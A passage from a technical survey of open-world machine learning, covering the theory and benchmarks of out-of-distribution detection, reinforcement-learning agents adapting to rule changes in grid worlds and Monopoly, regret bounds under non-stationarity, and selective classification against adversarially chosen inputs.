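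Detection can be unlearnable even when the known and unknown distributions never overlap, as Fang and colleagues also show. Their theorem covers any class of classifiers with a finite VC dimension in which every input is rejected by at least one classifier and there is no limit on how many inputs a classifier may accept. For fully connected neural networks, they show that some network size makes detection learnable in this setting if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits. With a single known category, the class must also contain practically every way of dividing those images into known and unknown, so detection is learnable only with a network far too large to build.

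More useful assumptions restrict what the unknown inputs can be:

- The known inputs come from one of finitely many distributions, and for each of these a single classifier does nearly as well as possible both on it and on every unknown distribution that might accompany it. With a bounded input space, this is necessary and sufficient, and the excess error shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n with n training examples.
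- The class contains a perfect classifier for every case, it has a finite Natarajan dimension (the counterpart of VC dimension for several categories), and the inputs are spread over a bounded region without extreme peaks or gaps.
- A minimum distance τ separates all unknown inputs from all known ones. In a closed and bounded input space, a detector that looks at the distance to the nearest training examples then gets as close to perfect as one likes, provided the known categories are themselves learnable.

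Fang and colleagues think the minimum distance is realistic when the unknown images differ in both content and style, as photographs of textures differ from handwritten digits. It is much less realistic for two collections of everyday photographs with similar categories, because the collections may overlap, and the paper leaves the theory of such cases open. Fang and colleagues obtain similar impossibility results when they measure performance by AUROC instead of error rate, and conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

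### How many examples are enough?

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found these results too pessimistic, given how well detectors do on many benchmarks. They attribute the pessimism to requiring a single rate for every distribution. Uniform learnability requires that one sample size, fixed in advance for a given accuracy, be enough for all distributions. Under non-uniform learnability, the learner still reaches that accuracy on every distribution, but the number of examples it needs can differ between them.

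Their basic learner accepts an input only if the training data rule out the possibility that it is unknown. If a minimum distance τ separates known from unknown inputs, the learner accepts everything within τ of a training example and rejects the rest. It never accepts an unknown input, but it wrongly rejects known inputs that are too far from every example so far. It can estimate how often this happens by testing fresh known inputs, and request more data until the rate is low enough.

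A rough calculation shows how much data that could take. Suppose the known inputs fall somewhere in a 10-by-10 square, with τ = 1, and divide the square into 225 cells whose diagonals are shorter than τ. A known input can only be rejected if its cell contains no training example. With N cells and n examples, the expected share of known inputs in such cells is at most N/(e·n), where e ≈ 2.718, so about 8,300 examples keep it below 1%. In ten dimensions, the same argument gives about 10^15 cells and requires 4 × 10^16 examples. Real images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixels, so this overstates how much data they need. If nobody knows in advance how large the known region is, no fixed number of examples is enough for every possible region, although the learner will eventually see enough examples for any given one.

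| What one assumes | Sample size may depend on the case | One sample size for all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown inputs never overlap | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| A minimum distance separates them | Learnable | Learnable if the known region has a bounded size |
| No overlap, and the density of either the known or the unknown inputs varies smoothly | Learnable | Learnable if the known region has a bounded size |
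| No overlap, and the known region is convex | Not learnable in two or more dimensions | Not learnable in two or more dimensions |
| No overlap, and the known region is convex and its inputs have a density | Learnable | Not learnable, even with a bounded size |

The result in the first row strengthens the negative result and disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. If we assume only that known and unknown inputs don't overlap, there may be unknown inputs between any two training examples, however many examples there are. This can't happen if the known inputs form a convex region, because such a region contains the straight line between any two of its points. The learner can therefore treat inputs that lie between training examples as known.

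Garov and Chaudhuri also let the learner know α. This makes no difference when perfect detection is possible, but it can turn failure into success in cases with overlap, such as the hidden battery, because the robot would then know whether accepting or rejecting is the better choice.

Both papers agree that whether detection is possible depends on the assumptions. Garov and Chaudhuri think it plausible that practical detectors succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties of this sort. That seems right to me for the benchmarks, but the most helpful property is a minimum distance to the unknown inputs, and a developer can't check it before deployment because nobody has collected those inputs.

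### Distance and uncertainty as stand-ins

Practical detectors usually rely on a trained classifier's features (the internal numbers from which it derives its answer) or its scores for the known categories, rather than on raw pixels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither kind of detector measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. Feature-based detectors measure whether the input's features lie far from those of the training data, while score-based detectors measure how uncertain the classifier is about which known label to assign. A network that has learned to tell cats from dogs needs only the features that separate the two, and an aeroplane may happen to have the ones that indicate a dog.

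In a small demonstration, a network trained on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. Its training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped almost entirely. A standard distance-based detector achieved an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

Li and colleagues tested how far this explains the failures of larger networks, using four networks trained on ImageNet and three collections of unfamiliar images. For each pairing of network and collection, they built an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar features. On the hardest collection, even the oracle could not clearly separate the two groups. Li and colleagues call the oracle's remaining error irreducible. That is a little strong, since a non-linear classifier might separate features that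 a linear one can't, but the oracle already has examples of the unfamiliar inputs, which a real detector would lack.

The distance-based detector did worse than the oracle, largely because it also counted irrelevant differences. Keeping only the directions in feature space that best revealed a given collection of unfamiliar inputs raised the detector's AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one collection made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know what the unfamiliar inputs will look like can't tell which directions to keep.

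Score-based detectors mistake some familiar images for unfamiliar ones, and some unfamiliar images for familiar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the network has low confidence in any one label even though the image is familiar. The AUROC for separating these photographs from unfamiliar ones was only about 60%. Networks also labelled pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet category, about as confidently as familiar images. Across 14 models and all three collections, the highest softmax probability had an average false-positive rate of 66.5% at 95% acceptance, and three other scores each averaged above 60%. The good AUROC values that Hendrycks and Gimpel reported came from easier pairs of datasets.

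A natural alternative is to model the known inputs directly and reject whatever is improbable. Li and colleagues object that a low probability under the known distribution isn't enough. By Bayes' rule, what matters is the ratio

p(x | unknown) / p(x | known),

and the known distribution supplies only the denominator. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, with dogs and cats equally common. Each dog breed is then a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that tracks breeds will rate an ordinary dog as far more suspicious than a cat, which is useless for spotting aeroplanes.

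A better model of the known data can even make a worse detector. In one of their examples, known inputs follow a bell curve centred at 0 and unknown inputs follow one centred at 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the known inputs rejects values far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A model centred far to the left fits the known inputs badly, but it assigns lower probability to larger values, and its AUROC is 92.1%. It does better here because the unknown inputs lie on the right. If they lay on the left, it would do much worse than guessing.

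### What a weak detector costs

Because unknown inputs are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are unknown, and a detector accepts 95% of the known inputs and 30% of the unknown ones. It rejects 495 of the 9,900 known inputs and 70 of the 100 unknown ones. Only about one in eight of its 565 alarms is correct, and it still accepts 30 unknown inputs.

The detector still reduces the share of unknown inputs among those the system acts on from 1% to about 0.3%. The company pays for 565 reviews and avoids acting on 70 unknown inputs, so the detector is worth using if acting on an unknown input costs more than about eight reviews, as it easily could in medicine or driving. With the average false-positive rate of 66.5% from the experiments above, only about one alarm in sixteen would be correct, and the break-even point would be about sixteen reviews.

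For half its alarms to be correct while it still catches 70 unknown inputs, the detector would have to accept 99.3% of known inputs instead of 95%. Moving the threshold can't achieve this, because a threshold that accepts more known inputs also accepts more unknown ones, so the company needs a score that better separates the two.

### Does scale help, or practice on outliers?

Larger models with broader training detect unfamiliar images better. On the hardest collection, the false-positive rate of the softmax score fell from 83% for a small network trained on ImageNet to 56% for a large one pretrained on internet-scale data. On textures it fell from 71% to 48%. But Li and colleagues found that, on the hardest collection, features that separate familiar from unfamiliar images appeared very slowly as models grew. The oracle's error was still above 5% for the largest model, and the best practical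 detector did much worse than the oracle.

Some of the improvement may also come from testing models on supposedly unfamiliar inputs that were in their training data. In a comparison of 54 models, detection generally improved with accuracy on ImageNet, but some models did much better than others with similar accuracy. Those models had earlier been trained on a larger version of ImageNet, which was also the source of the "unfamiliar" images. Outsiders can't rule out this kind of overlap for most foundation models.

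More examples of the same known categories, however, can make some detectors worse at recognising unfamiliar inputs. These detectors measure epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which settings of the model's parameters are right. This uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, even though the number of unknown things in the world stays the same. When Li and colleagues gave such a detector more training images of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, its ability to recognise unfamiliar inputs fell towards that of an ordinary network.

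Outlier exposure shows the network unfamiliar images during training and penalises it unless it spreads its probability evenly over the known categories. With everyday photographs as the outliers, this improved detection on most of the collections with new categories, but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. It also reduced accuracy on altered or differently sourced images of the known categories by more than 10%, which detection scores don't show. A network trained to give low confidence on strange images also gives low confidence on a blurred photograph of a car, which it should still classify as a car.

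Adding an explicit "anything else" category has a similar limitation. In one experiment, a network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It correctly assigned bottles and cans to the "anything else" category but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

### A list of labels is still a closed set

*Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) argues that vision-language models still make the closed-set assumption, even though they have been trained on pictures of nearly everything, because they classify images using a limited list of labels called the query set. A typical model, such as CLIP, turns images and text into vectors that it can compare. The user supplies the query set, and the model picks the label whose vector is most similar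 to the image's. The model may be able to recognise a scooter, but if the query set contains only "bicycle" and "pushchair", it must choose one of them.

They tested six such classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and showed them every image twice. The first time, the list contained all 1,000 labels. The second time, it lacked the correct one, so any answer was an error. They then checked whether the models' uncertainty could distinguish the first round's correct answers from the second round's errors.

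CLIP gave 31,023 correct answers in the first round and 50,000 wrong ones in the second, where every answer had to be wrong. Accepting all of these answers would give 38% accuracy. A threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers raised accuracy among the accepted answers only to 46%. The best of the six models reached 58% with the same rule. These thresholds accepted about 69% of the wrong answers for CLIP and 53% for the best model, false-positive rates close to those Li and colleagues measured for ordinary classifiers. A threshold strict enough to make 95% of the accepted answers right rejected almost nine in ten correct answers even for the best model.

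The test is harsh because every image appears once as an unknown, whereas unknowns are usually rarer in practice, and because ImageNet contains so many dog breeds that removing the correct breed leaves several similar ones. The models are also several years old. But the argument about the list doesn't depend on the test's difficulty or the models' age.

Seven object detectors had the same weakness, although most already included a "background" option for objects not on the list. They produced between 100,000 and 1.5 million wrong detections on 4,952 street and household scenes, with the labels of all annotated objects removed. Many of those detections had low scores, so the count exaggerates the problem. But with a threshold that kept 95% of correct detections, at most about one in five accepted detections was correct.

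Adding every word in the dictionary to the list of labels is unlikely to help. Miller and colleagues found that longer lists worsened both ordinary classification and the rejection of unknowns, since each new label is another chance to pick the wrong one. They also tried adding random strings such as "braxl" to the list and counting an image as unknown if it resembled one of these more than any real label.

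### Models that answer in words

Newer models can describe an image without choosing from a fixed list of labels. An operator may still impose a list by asking "Is this a bicycle or a pushchair?", but the model can answer "neither". "Unfamiliar" is also harder to define for such a model, because its categories have no fixed boundary and its training data are usually secret.

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses familiar objects in circumstances that training probably neglected, instead of new categories. An object qualifies if it has little to do with the main subject of the picture or appears in an unusual form. For example, a bicycle half-hidden behind a market stall qualifies, but one that fills the frame does not.

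To find such cases automatically, they use pointwise mutual information, which measures how strongly an image x supports a description c:

PMI(x, c) = log [p(x, c) / (p(x)·p(c))].

If 1% of all captions mention a bicycle, but 60% of captions for images like this one do, the PMI is log 60, or about 4.1. If only 2% do, the PMI is about 0.7. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly, but CLIP-type models learn scores that rise and fall with the PMI for a given image. Lin and colleagues treated an object as hard if several such models all gave it weak support, and as simple if the models disagreed. People then checked the selection. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, 18,000 of them hard, and progresses from recognising objects to counting and reasoning about them.

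All the objects belong to common categories, but the ten vision-language models in the study still did notably worse on them than on ordinary images. The method partly guarantees this by selecting objects that related models find difficult. The result is useful evidence that broad training leaves gaps even among everyday things, but it measures whether models answer correctly on odd inputs, not whether they notice that the inputs are odd.

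A language model that can detect unfamiliar inputs may still fail to abstain at the right times. The question "What did the previous tenant of this flat eat on 3 May?" is phrased in an ordinary way, but no model can answer it. A puzzle in an invented language may resemble nothing in the training data and still be solvable from the grammar printed above it. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag the puzzle but not the question. A test of abstention has to count both how many unanswerable questions the model declines and how many answerable ones it refuses, because a model that declines everything would get a perfect score on the first count alone.

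Li and colleagues found that a language model's uncertainty can be a poor signal that the dataset has changed. They used BART, a fairly small model, trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on familiar data. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, four uncertainty scores failed to flag 95% to 96% of sentence pairs from image captions, about the same as rejecting one input in twenty at random. They failed to flag 83% to 88% of pairs adapted from a question-answering dataset.

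The caption result is less alarming than it looks, because the task is the same and only the source of the sentences has changed. The model may well be answering correctly, in which case rejecting the input would be a mistake. Li and colleagues urge developers to decide whether a system should cope with a shift or report it. The question-answering pairs are more worrying because they come from a different task.

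### Learning from the unknowns themselves

The impossibility results above assume that the learner trains only on known inputs. The computer scientist Xuefeng Du relaxes this assumption in what he calls unknown-aware learning, which also uses artificial outliers and unlabelled data from deployment.

Developers can generate artificial outliers instead of collecting real ones. For the delivery robot, one could generate points just outside the cloud of bicycle features and train the network to treat them as unknown. This tightens the boundary of the known region, as a smaller distance limit did for Bendale and Boult's NNO. Like NNO, the network still fails to flag electric bicycles whose features lie inside the cloud.

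Unlabelled deployment data contain real unknowns, mixed in with everything else. Let π be the share of unknowns in the system's log. The density of the log, divided by that of a trusted set of known inputs, is

p(x | log) / p(x | known) = (1 − π) + π · p(x | unknown) / p(x | known).

The last fraction is the ratio that Li and colleagues say a detector should estimate, and the whole expression increases with it. With enough data, a classifier trained to distinguish logged inputs from trusted ones will therefore rank inputs in the ideal order, without any labelled unknowns.

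The amount of data needed depends on how common unknown inputs are. Suppose they all fall in a region that contains 0.1% of known inputs. About 10 of 10,000 trusted inputs will then fall in that region. If 1% of the log is unknown, about 110 of 10,000 logged inputs will fall there, and the excess is easy to detect. If only one logged input in 10,000 is unknown, the count is 11 instead of 10, and no method could detect the difference. The formula also assumes that the known inputs in the log still follow the trusted distribution. If they have drifted, the classifier will flag the drift as well.

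Du has extended this line of work to hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact) and to malicious prompts. Both fit the same scheme because a log of a chatbot's answers mixes true statements with invented ones, and a log of its prompts mixes harmless requests with attacks. The method needs the unwanted kind to have occurred many times already, so it can help a system recognise later cases but not the first one.

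## How do reinforcement-learning agents cope when the rules of their environment change?

Unlike the detectors described so far, a reinforcement-learning agent largely determines its own inputs, because what it sees next depends on where it goes. If its surroundings change, it may have to act before it sees any sign of the change.

### The parts of a decision process

Researchers usually describe the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts. Novelty, meaning a change that violates the agent's model of its environment, can alter any of them. For the delivery robot:

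- States: the situations the robot can be in, such as its position and its cargo. Heavy rain may create a state that never came up in training, such as a flooded underpass.
- Actions: what the robot can do in each state. A jammed wheel takes away its left turns.
- Transitions: P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. On a freshly polished floor, braking takes the robot a metre further.
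- Reward: R(s, a), the number the robot receives for taking action a in state s. The company may start to deduct points for late parcels.

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy picks an action in each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is below 1 so that later rewards count for less. Standard methods assume that the transitions and rewards never change. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) studies what happens when a sudden, previously unseen change turns one MDP into another.

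Some of these changes don't matter. A repainted wall looks different to a robot's camera but doesn't change the best route, so an out-of-distribution detector might raise a false alarm. The same detector would miss a new lock on an old door, because the door looks the same. The robot can detect that change only when its key doesn't turn.

Improvements are even harder to notice. If somebody removes the lock from a door that the robot has learned to avoid, the robot keeps delivering parcels by its detour and gets no sign that a shorter route exists. It has to try the door occasionally, which takes time. Other experiments are dangerous, such as driving onto a frozen pond to see whether the ice will hold. A classifier's developers can give it more images of an unfamiliar object, but an agent often has to collect its own evidence by acting.

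### Surprises chosen by outsiders

DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded much of the work on this problem through its Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-World Novelty (SAIL-ON) programme. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) reports that the programme counted a situation as novel if it broke a stated or unstated assumption in the agent's model of its environment, including other agents. Novelty therefore depends on the agent. A third die is novel to a player whose model assumes two dice, but not to one whose model treats the number of dice as a variable.

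If the same people build the agent and choose the surprises, they will probably choose ones it can handle. SAIL-ON therefore separated the two jobs. Kejriwal and Thomas's group at the University of Southern California built a Monopoly simulator, and teams elsewhere built the agents. The group kept a library of about 45 to 50 surprises, called novelties, hidden from those teams.

Each test is a tournament of, say, 40 games. A new rule takes effect partway through, and the teams don't know in advance when. The evaluators record the agent's win rate before the change, after it, and towards the end of the tournament, as well as whether the agent correctly signals that something has changed. The agent may not go offline to retrain. Because the dice add so much luck, the evaluators run several tournaments for each new rule.

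This is a much better test than one the developers set for themselves, though it isn't perfectly blind. The evaluators occasionally released some of the novelties they had used, and they trusted the teams not to exploit clues in the software. The teams also knew a change was coming, which the developers of a deployed system often don't know.

### A door that needs a different key

*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) is a much simpler test bed. An agent moves around a grid of squares, picks up a key, opens a door and walks to a green square. At first the yellow key opens the door. Then, without warning, only the blue key does, though the grid looks the same.

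They classify novelties by what happens to the shortest solution:

- Barrier: the solution gets longer. The door needs two keys instead of one.
- Delta: the length stays the same. The door needs the blue key instead of the yellow one.
- Shortcut: the solution gets shorter. Lava that used to end the episode (one attempt, after which the grid resets) becomes safe to cross.

NovGrid also distinguishes changes to objects from changes to the agent's own actions, such as a "forward" command that now moves the agent two squares. It comes with eleven ready-made novelties. None changes the reward for reaching the goal, so NovGrid mostly tests changes in the transitions.

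Four metrics describe how an agent copes:

- Resilience: how much better the old policy does than random moves in the changed environment, before any further learning.
- One-shot adaptive performance: how well the agent does after one episode in the changed environment.
- Adaptive efficiency: how many steps the agent needs before its performance levels off.
- Asymptotic adaptive performance: the level it finally reaches, again compared with random moves.

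As a demonstration, Balloch, Lin and colleagues trained an agent with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, on a six-by-six grid. They swapped the keys after 500,000 steps, or just under 2,000 episodes. The agent's resilience was 0.05 on a scale where random moves score 0 and a perfect score is close to 1, so its old policy had become almost useless. Its score reached 0.22 after one episode, then took about 300,000 steps to level off at roughly 0.8. That is some 1,200 episodes at the earlier average of about 250 steps each. PPO had no special means of adapting, and Balloch and colleagues offer the result as a lower bound for later methods to beat.

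Papers define resilience differently, so readers should check the definitions before comparing results. Balloch's thesis defines it as the drop from the agent's earlier performance, so a high number is bad there but good in the NovGrid paper.

### Monopoly with altered rules

In Monopoly, players buy properties and charge each other rent. They can raise a property's rent by building on it, but only once they own every property of its colour. Kejriwal and Thomas give an example in which Boardwalk, the most expensive property, is given its own colour. Its owner can then build there without buying another property first. A player who overlooks this change can still make legal moves, but gives up an advantage to anyone who notices it.

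The agent in Peng, Balloch and Riedl (2021), *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games*, stores the rules as a graph of facts, such as the price of each property. It checks the graph after every move and treats any changed fact or rule as a novelty. A loaded die takes longer to detect because the agent has to see enough rolls. In a test by the University of Southern California group, the agent detected 73.8% of the hidden novelties, each in a single step, with no false alarms. Its win rate didn't always fall when it missed a novelty, so some misses may have been harmless.

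Recovery took much longer than detection. In a separate experiment, Peng, Balloch and Riedl raised the price of many properties to $1,499 or cut their rent to zero. The agent's win rate against a rule-based opponent fell from about 48% to about 25%, then returned to about 50% with retraining. A standard agent without the graph also recovered, but more slowly. Both agents retrained offline, which SAIL-ON's rules forbid. Peng and colleagues expect similar results for an agent that learns during play, but they did not test one in this experiment.

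*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes a Monopoly agent that adapts to rule changes without retraining. The agent looks one move ahead and scores each possible result with a formula that contains the current rents, prices and dice probabilities. When it observes a new rent, it puts that number into the formula and can play differently on its next move.

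The outside evaluators ran trials of 100 games against three simple opponents, with one novelty per trial. Before the novelty appeared, the agent won 76.5% of its games. Each table cell gives the share of trials in which the agent correctly detected the novelty, followed by the share of games it won afterwards.

| Type of novelty | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class (a new type of object or action) | 40% / 71% | 47% / 65% | 48% / 29% |
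| Attribute (a changed price or rent, for example) | 90% / 70% | 90% / 94% | 75% / 62% |
| Representation (a rearranged board, for example) | 52% / 75% | 32% / 78% | 32% / 82% |

How often the agent detected a novelty had little bearing on how often it won. It detected hard representation novelties in only a third of the trials, yet won more often than before. It detected hard class novelties in almost half the trials, but its win rate fell to 29%, barely above the 25% expected among four equal players. The best competing team won 43% of these games. The agent's win rate probably fell because the formula can account for a new rent but not a new type of property or action. It won 94% of games with medium attribute novelties.

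This agent uses planning, not reinforcement learning. Kejriwal and Thomas report that two of the first three teams they evaluated didn't use reinforcement learning either. So the programme's Monopoly results show that an agent can adapt within a few moves when its developers have given it an explicit model of the game, but they provide less evidence about agents that have to learn such a model themselves.

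### What speeds adaptation and what slows it

In his thesis, Balloch tested learning agents more systematically, comparing plain PPO with ten variants that explore in different ways. After the key change, PPO needed 1.5 million steps on average to recover 95% of its best performance, while NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the network's weights, needed 0.97 million. When harmless lava became deadly, PPO needed 2.6 million steps, while RE3, which encourages the agent to visit varied states, needed 0.9 million.

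Some kinds of exploration didn't help. A curiosity method that rewards the agent for finding surprising effects of its own actions needed 7.6 million steps to adapt after the lava change. Balloch suggests that such an agent may avoid the novelty because its own actions didn't cause it. The fastest methods to adapt relied on randomness or variety and tended to learn the original task more slowly, so a developer who chooses an algorithm by its training speed may pick one that adapts badly. All these averages exclude runs that never recovered.

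Balloch concludes that exploration helps less when the change makes the task harder. This conclusion fits one of his barrier tests, where walls turned into lava and the methods differed little compared with the variation between runs. It fits the deadly-lava test less well, where the slowest method took eight times as long as the fastest.

Another approach gives the agent a world model, which predicts the result of each action so that the agent can train on imagined episodes. Balloch compared PPO with two such agents. DreamerV2 uses a neural network as its world model and trains its policy entirely on imagined episodes. Balloch's own system, WorldCloner, uses if-then rules, such as "if the agent unlocks the door while carrying the yellow key, the door opens". If a rule fails twice in a row, WorldCloner starts learning again, correcting the rules that no longer fit and keeping the others.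 About 40% of its training uses imagined episodes.

| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different key | 2.25 million steps | 0.53 million | 0.98 million |
| Lava becomes safe | 0.14 million | never adapted | 0.08 million |
| Lava becomes deadly | 2.08 million | 1.05 million | 1.07 million |

DreamerV2 needed the fewest steps after the key change, but it made 382 million policy updates, against WorldCloner's 1.6 million. It never used the shortcut across the lava, even after 2.5 million steps. Its world model still predicted that lava was deadly, so the policy trained on those predictions avoided lava, and the agent never collected the experience that would have corrected the model. This failure was also hard to detect from its score. By the experiment's reward formula, the old route took about 22 steps and the new one about 6, but each step reduced the reward so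 little that the old route still earned 97% of the new maximum.

These results come from three runs per method on small, predictable grids. WorldCloner also received the type, colour and position of every object directly from the simulator, whereas a robot would have to work them out from camera images. The number of steps also depends heavily on the set-up, so step counts can only be used to compare methods within one experiment. PPO took 0.3 million steps to adapt to a key change in the NovGrid paper, but 1.5 million and 2.25 million in the two experiments here.

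Two further problems slow adaptation. First, a neural network that trains on new data may overwrite knowledge that is still correct, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. WorldCloner's separate rules help to prevent this. Second, an agent gathers most of its experience along the route it usually takes, so its world model is poor everywhere else, where it may need to go after a change. Balloch trained the world model and the policy on different selections of past experience. When a simulated walking robot's thighs became shorter, this method adapted about 1.5 times as fast as random selection, but no faster than an existing method that favours new and surprising experiences.

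### Regret against a moving target

Theorists ask how much reward any agent must lose when its environment changes by a given amount. They measure the loss as regret, the gap between the agent and a reference policy. In a changing environment, no single policy may be a good reference, so dynamic regret compares the agent with the best policy for each moment. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it, the dynamic regret over T steps is

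E[ Σ (r(s_t, a*_t) − r(s_t, a_t)) ], summed over t = 1, …, T,

where a_t is the agent's action and a*_t is the action of the policy that is best for the MDP in force at time t. The reference policy therefore adjusts to every change immediately.

The variation budget V is the total amount of change:

V = Σ dist(M_t, M_{t−1}), summed over t = 2, …, T.

Here M_t is the MDP at time t, and the distance can be the sum of the differences in rewards and transition probabilities. Swapping the keys adds to V once, while a slowly wearing wheel adds a little at every step.

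*Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (2020) proves that for any algorithm, there is an environment in which the dynamic regret is at least proportional to

S^(1/3) · A^(1/3) · H^(2/3) · V^(1/3) · T^(2/3),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. Upper bounds for good algorithms typically grow with V and T in the same way.

The exponents come from an argument that *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) uses for a simpler problem. It divides the T steps into blocks of length L and starts a fresh problem in each block. The good and bad options differ by about 1/√L, which is too little for the learner to tell them apart reliably within L steps. Up to constants, the learner loses about 1/√L per step, or T/√L in total. Each new block uses about 1/√L of the budget, and there are T/L blocks, so V = T/L^(3/2). Solving for L gives L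 = (T/V)^(2/3), so the total loss T/√L is V^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

Dividing by T gives an average loss per step of (V/T)^(1/3). After a single change V stays fixed, so the average shrinks towards zero as T grows, and the agent eventually catches up. If the environment keeps changing at a steady rate, V grows in proportion to T and the average never shrinks. With rewards between 0 and 1, and again leaving out constants, a million steps give:

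| Total change V | Average loss per step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 |

In the last row, an upper bound of this form guarantees nothing, because it allows the agent to lose the maximum possible amount at every step, and no agent can do worse. Because of the cube root, halving the average loss requires an environment that changes eight times more slowly. The bound also grows with the number of states and actions, and a robot with a camera can see an enormous number of different images. But these are worst cases, and an agent may do far better if the changes follow a pattern it can learn.

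An algorithm does not always need V in advance. For the related problem of optimising a drifting function, *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) presents an algorithm that comes close to the best possible rate without it. But a developer still needs V to calculate a numerical guarantee, and V is unknown in an open world.

Theory also explains DreamerV2's trouble with the lava. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) studies agents that repeatedly choose among a few options. Even if the rewards contain little noise, the agent has to keep checking the options it has rejected, because they may have improved since it last tried them. These checks account for some of the agent's regret, which is the reward it loses by not always choosing the best option.

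### When the first mistake is fatal

Most of these experiments involve one sudden change. Balloch notes that his framework doesn't yet cover gradual drift or changes in other agents' behaviour. An LLM agent may face several such changes at once, in its tools, users and data.

Almost all these tests let the agent start again after a fatal mistake, which is a more serious omission for safety. In NovGrid, an agent that walks into deadly lava gets no reward for that episode and then begins the next one unharmed. In Monopoly, an agent that goes bankrupt loses one game out of 100. An agent that has learned to cross harmless lava will probably die in its first episode after the lava becomes deadly, because it gets no warning. In Balloch's comparison of world models, the adaptation metrics show that the best agents recovered after about a million steps, but not how often they died before then. The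 metrics therefore favour agents that experiment freely, which could be disastrous for a robot working beside a canal.

Regret has the same limitation. It adds up lost rewards, so a fatal mistake in one episode out of a thousand raises the average loss by at most a thousandth of what an episode can earn. Researchers can make the objective more sensitive to bad outcomes, but the guarantees then become much weaker. In *Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the lower bound on regret still grows with the two-thirds power of the number of episodes, but it also contains the factor

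(e^(2|β|H/3) − 1) / |β|,

where β sets the sensitivity to risk. With |β| = 1, this factor is about 785 for episodes of ten steps and about 617,000 for episodes of twenty. Even this version measures performance over many episodes, and an agent that must avoid an irreversible mistake the first time needs a different kind of guarantee.

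## What can be guaranteed about predictions when future inputs are arbitrary?

The regret bounds for changing environments depend on how much the environment changes, which nobody knows in an open world. Theorists have proved guarantees for predictions that don't depend on this amount and hold even if an opponent chooses the inputs. Some apply to systems that can decline to answer, and limit the errors among the answers they give. Others apply to systems that answer with a set of possibilities, and limit how often the set leaves out the correct answer over a long run.

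### One mistake is enough

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) starts with an attack that takes almost no skill. A spammer tries pictures on a filter for explicit images until one gets through, then sends that picture repeatedly. As in the hazard example, the filter then fails on everything this person sends, and a more accurate filter would only have made the search longer. Such failures can also happen without an attacker. A system trained on lung scans from before 2019 may miss the signs of COVID-19, and in 2020 a hospital would have sent it many scans showing them.

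Letting the filter abstain doesn't solve the problem on its own. A selective classifier consists of an ordinary classifier h and a set S of inputs on which it answers, and it rejects all others. Developers usually fix S before deployment by thresholding a confidence score. If S contains a single input that h gets wrong, the spammer can find it and repeat it. Developers weigh the error rate among accepted inputs against the share accepted, but *Know When to Abstain* (2025) describes shifts in the inputs as an underexplored challenge for selective classifiers.

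The learner therefore also needs access to the inputs that actually arrive, though without labels. Looking at them together can reveal a pattern that looking at one input might miss, such as five thousand near-copies of an odd picture in one day.

### Fraud on a line

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with the problem of learning an interval on a line. Suppose a bank must recognise fraudulent payments from the amount alone, and knows that all fraudulent amounts lie in one interval.

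In the easy case, the bank's records contain both fraudulent and legitimate payments. All recorded payments from €300 to €500 were fraudulent, and the nearest legitimate ones were €280 and €530. The interval must then include every amount from €300 to €500, but not €280 or €530. If the bank passes amounts between €280 and €300 and between €500 and €530 to an employee, the classifier makes no errors, whatever amounts the fraudsters choose.

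In the hard case, the records contain 1,000 different amounts, all legitimate. The fraudulent interval must lie between two neighbouring amounts, but it could be any two. To avoid all errors, a bank that had to choose S now would have to reject every new amount.

The bank then receives 1,000 new payments without labels. It rejects all payments in any gap that contains more than 31 of them and treats the rest as legitimate. All the fraud lies in one gap, so the bank makes no errors if it rejected that gap and at most 31 (3.1%) if it didn't. For example, if a fraudster sends 500 payments of €412.37, they all fall in the same gap and the bank rejects them.

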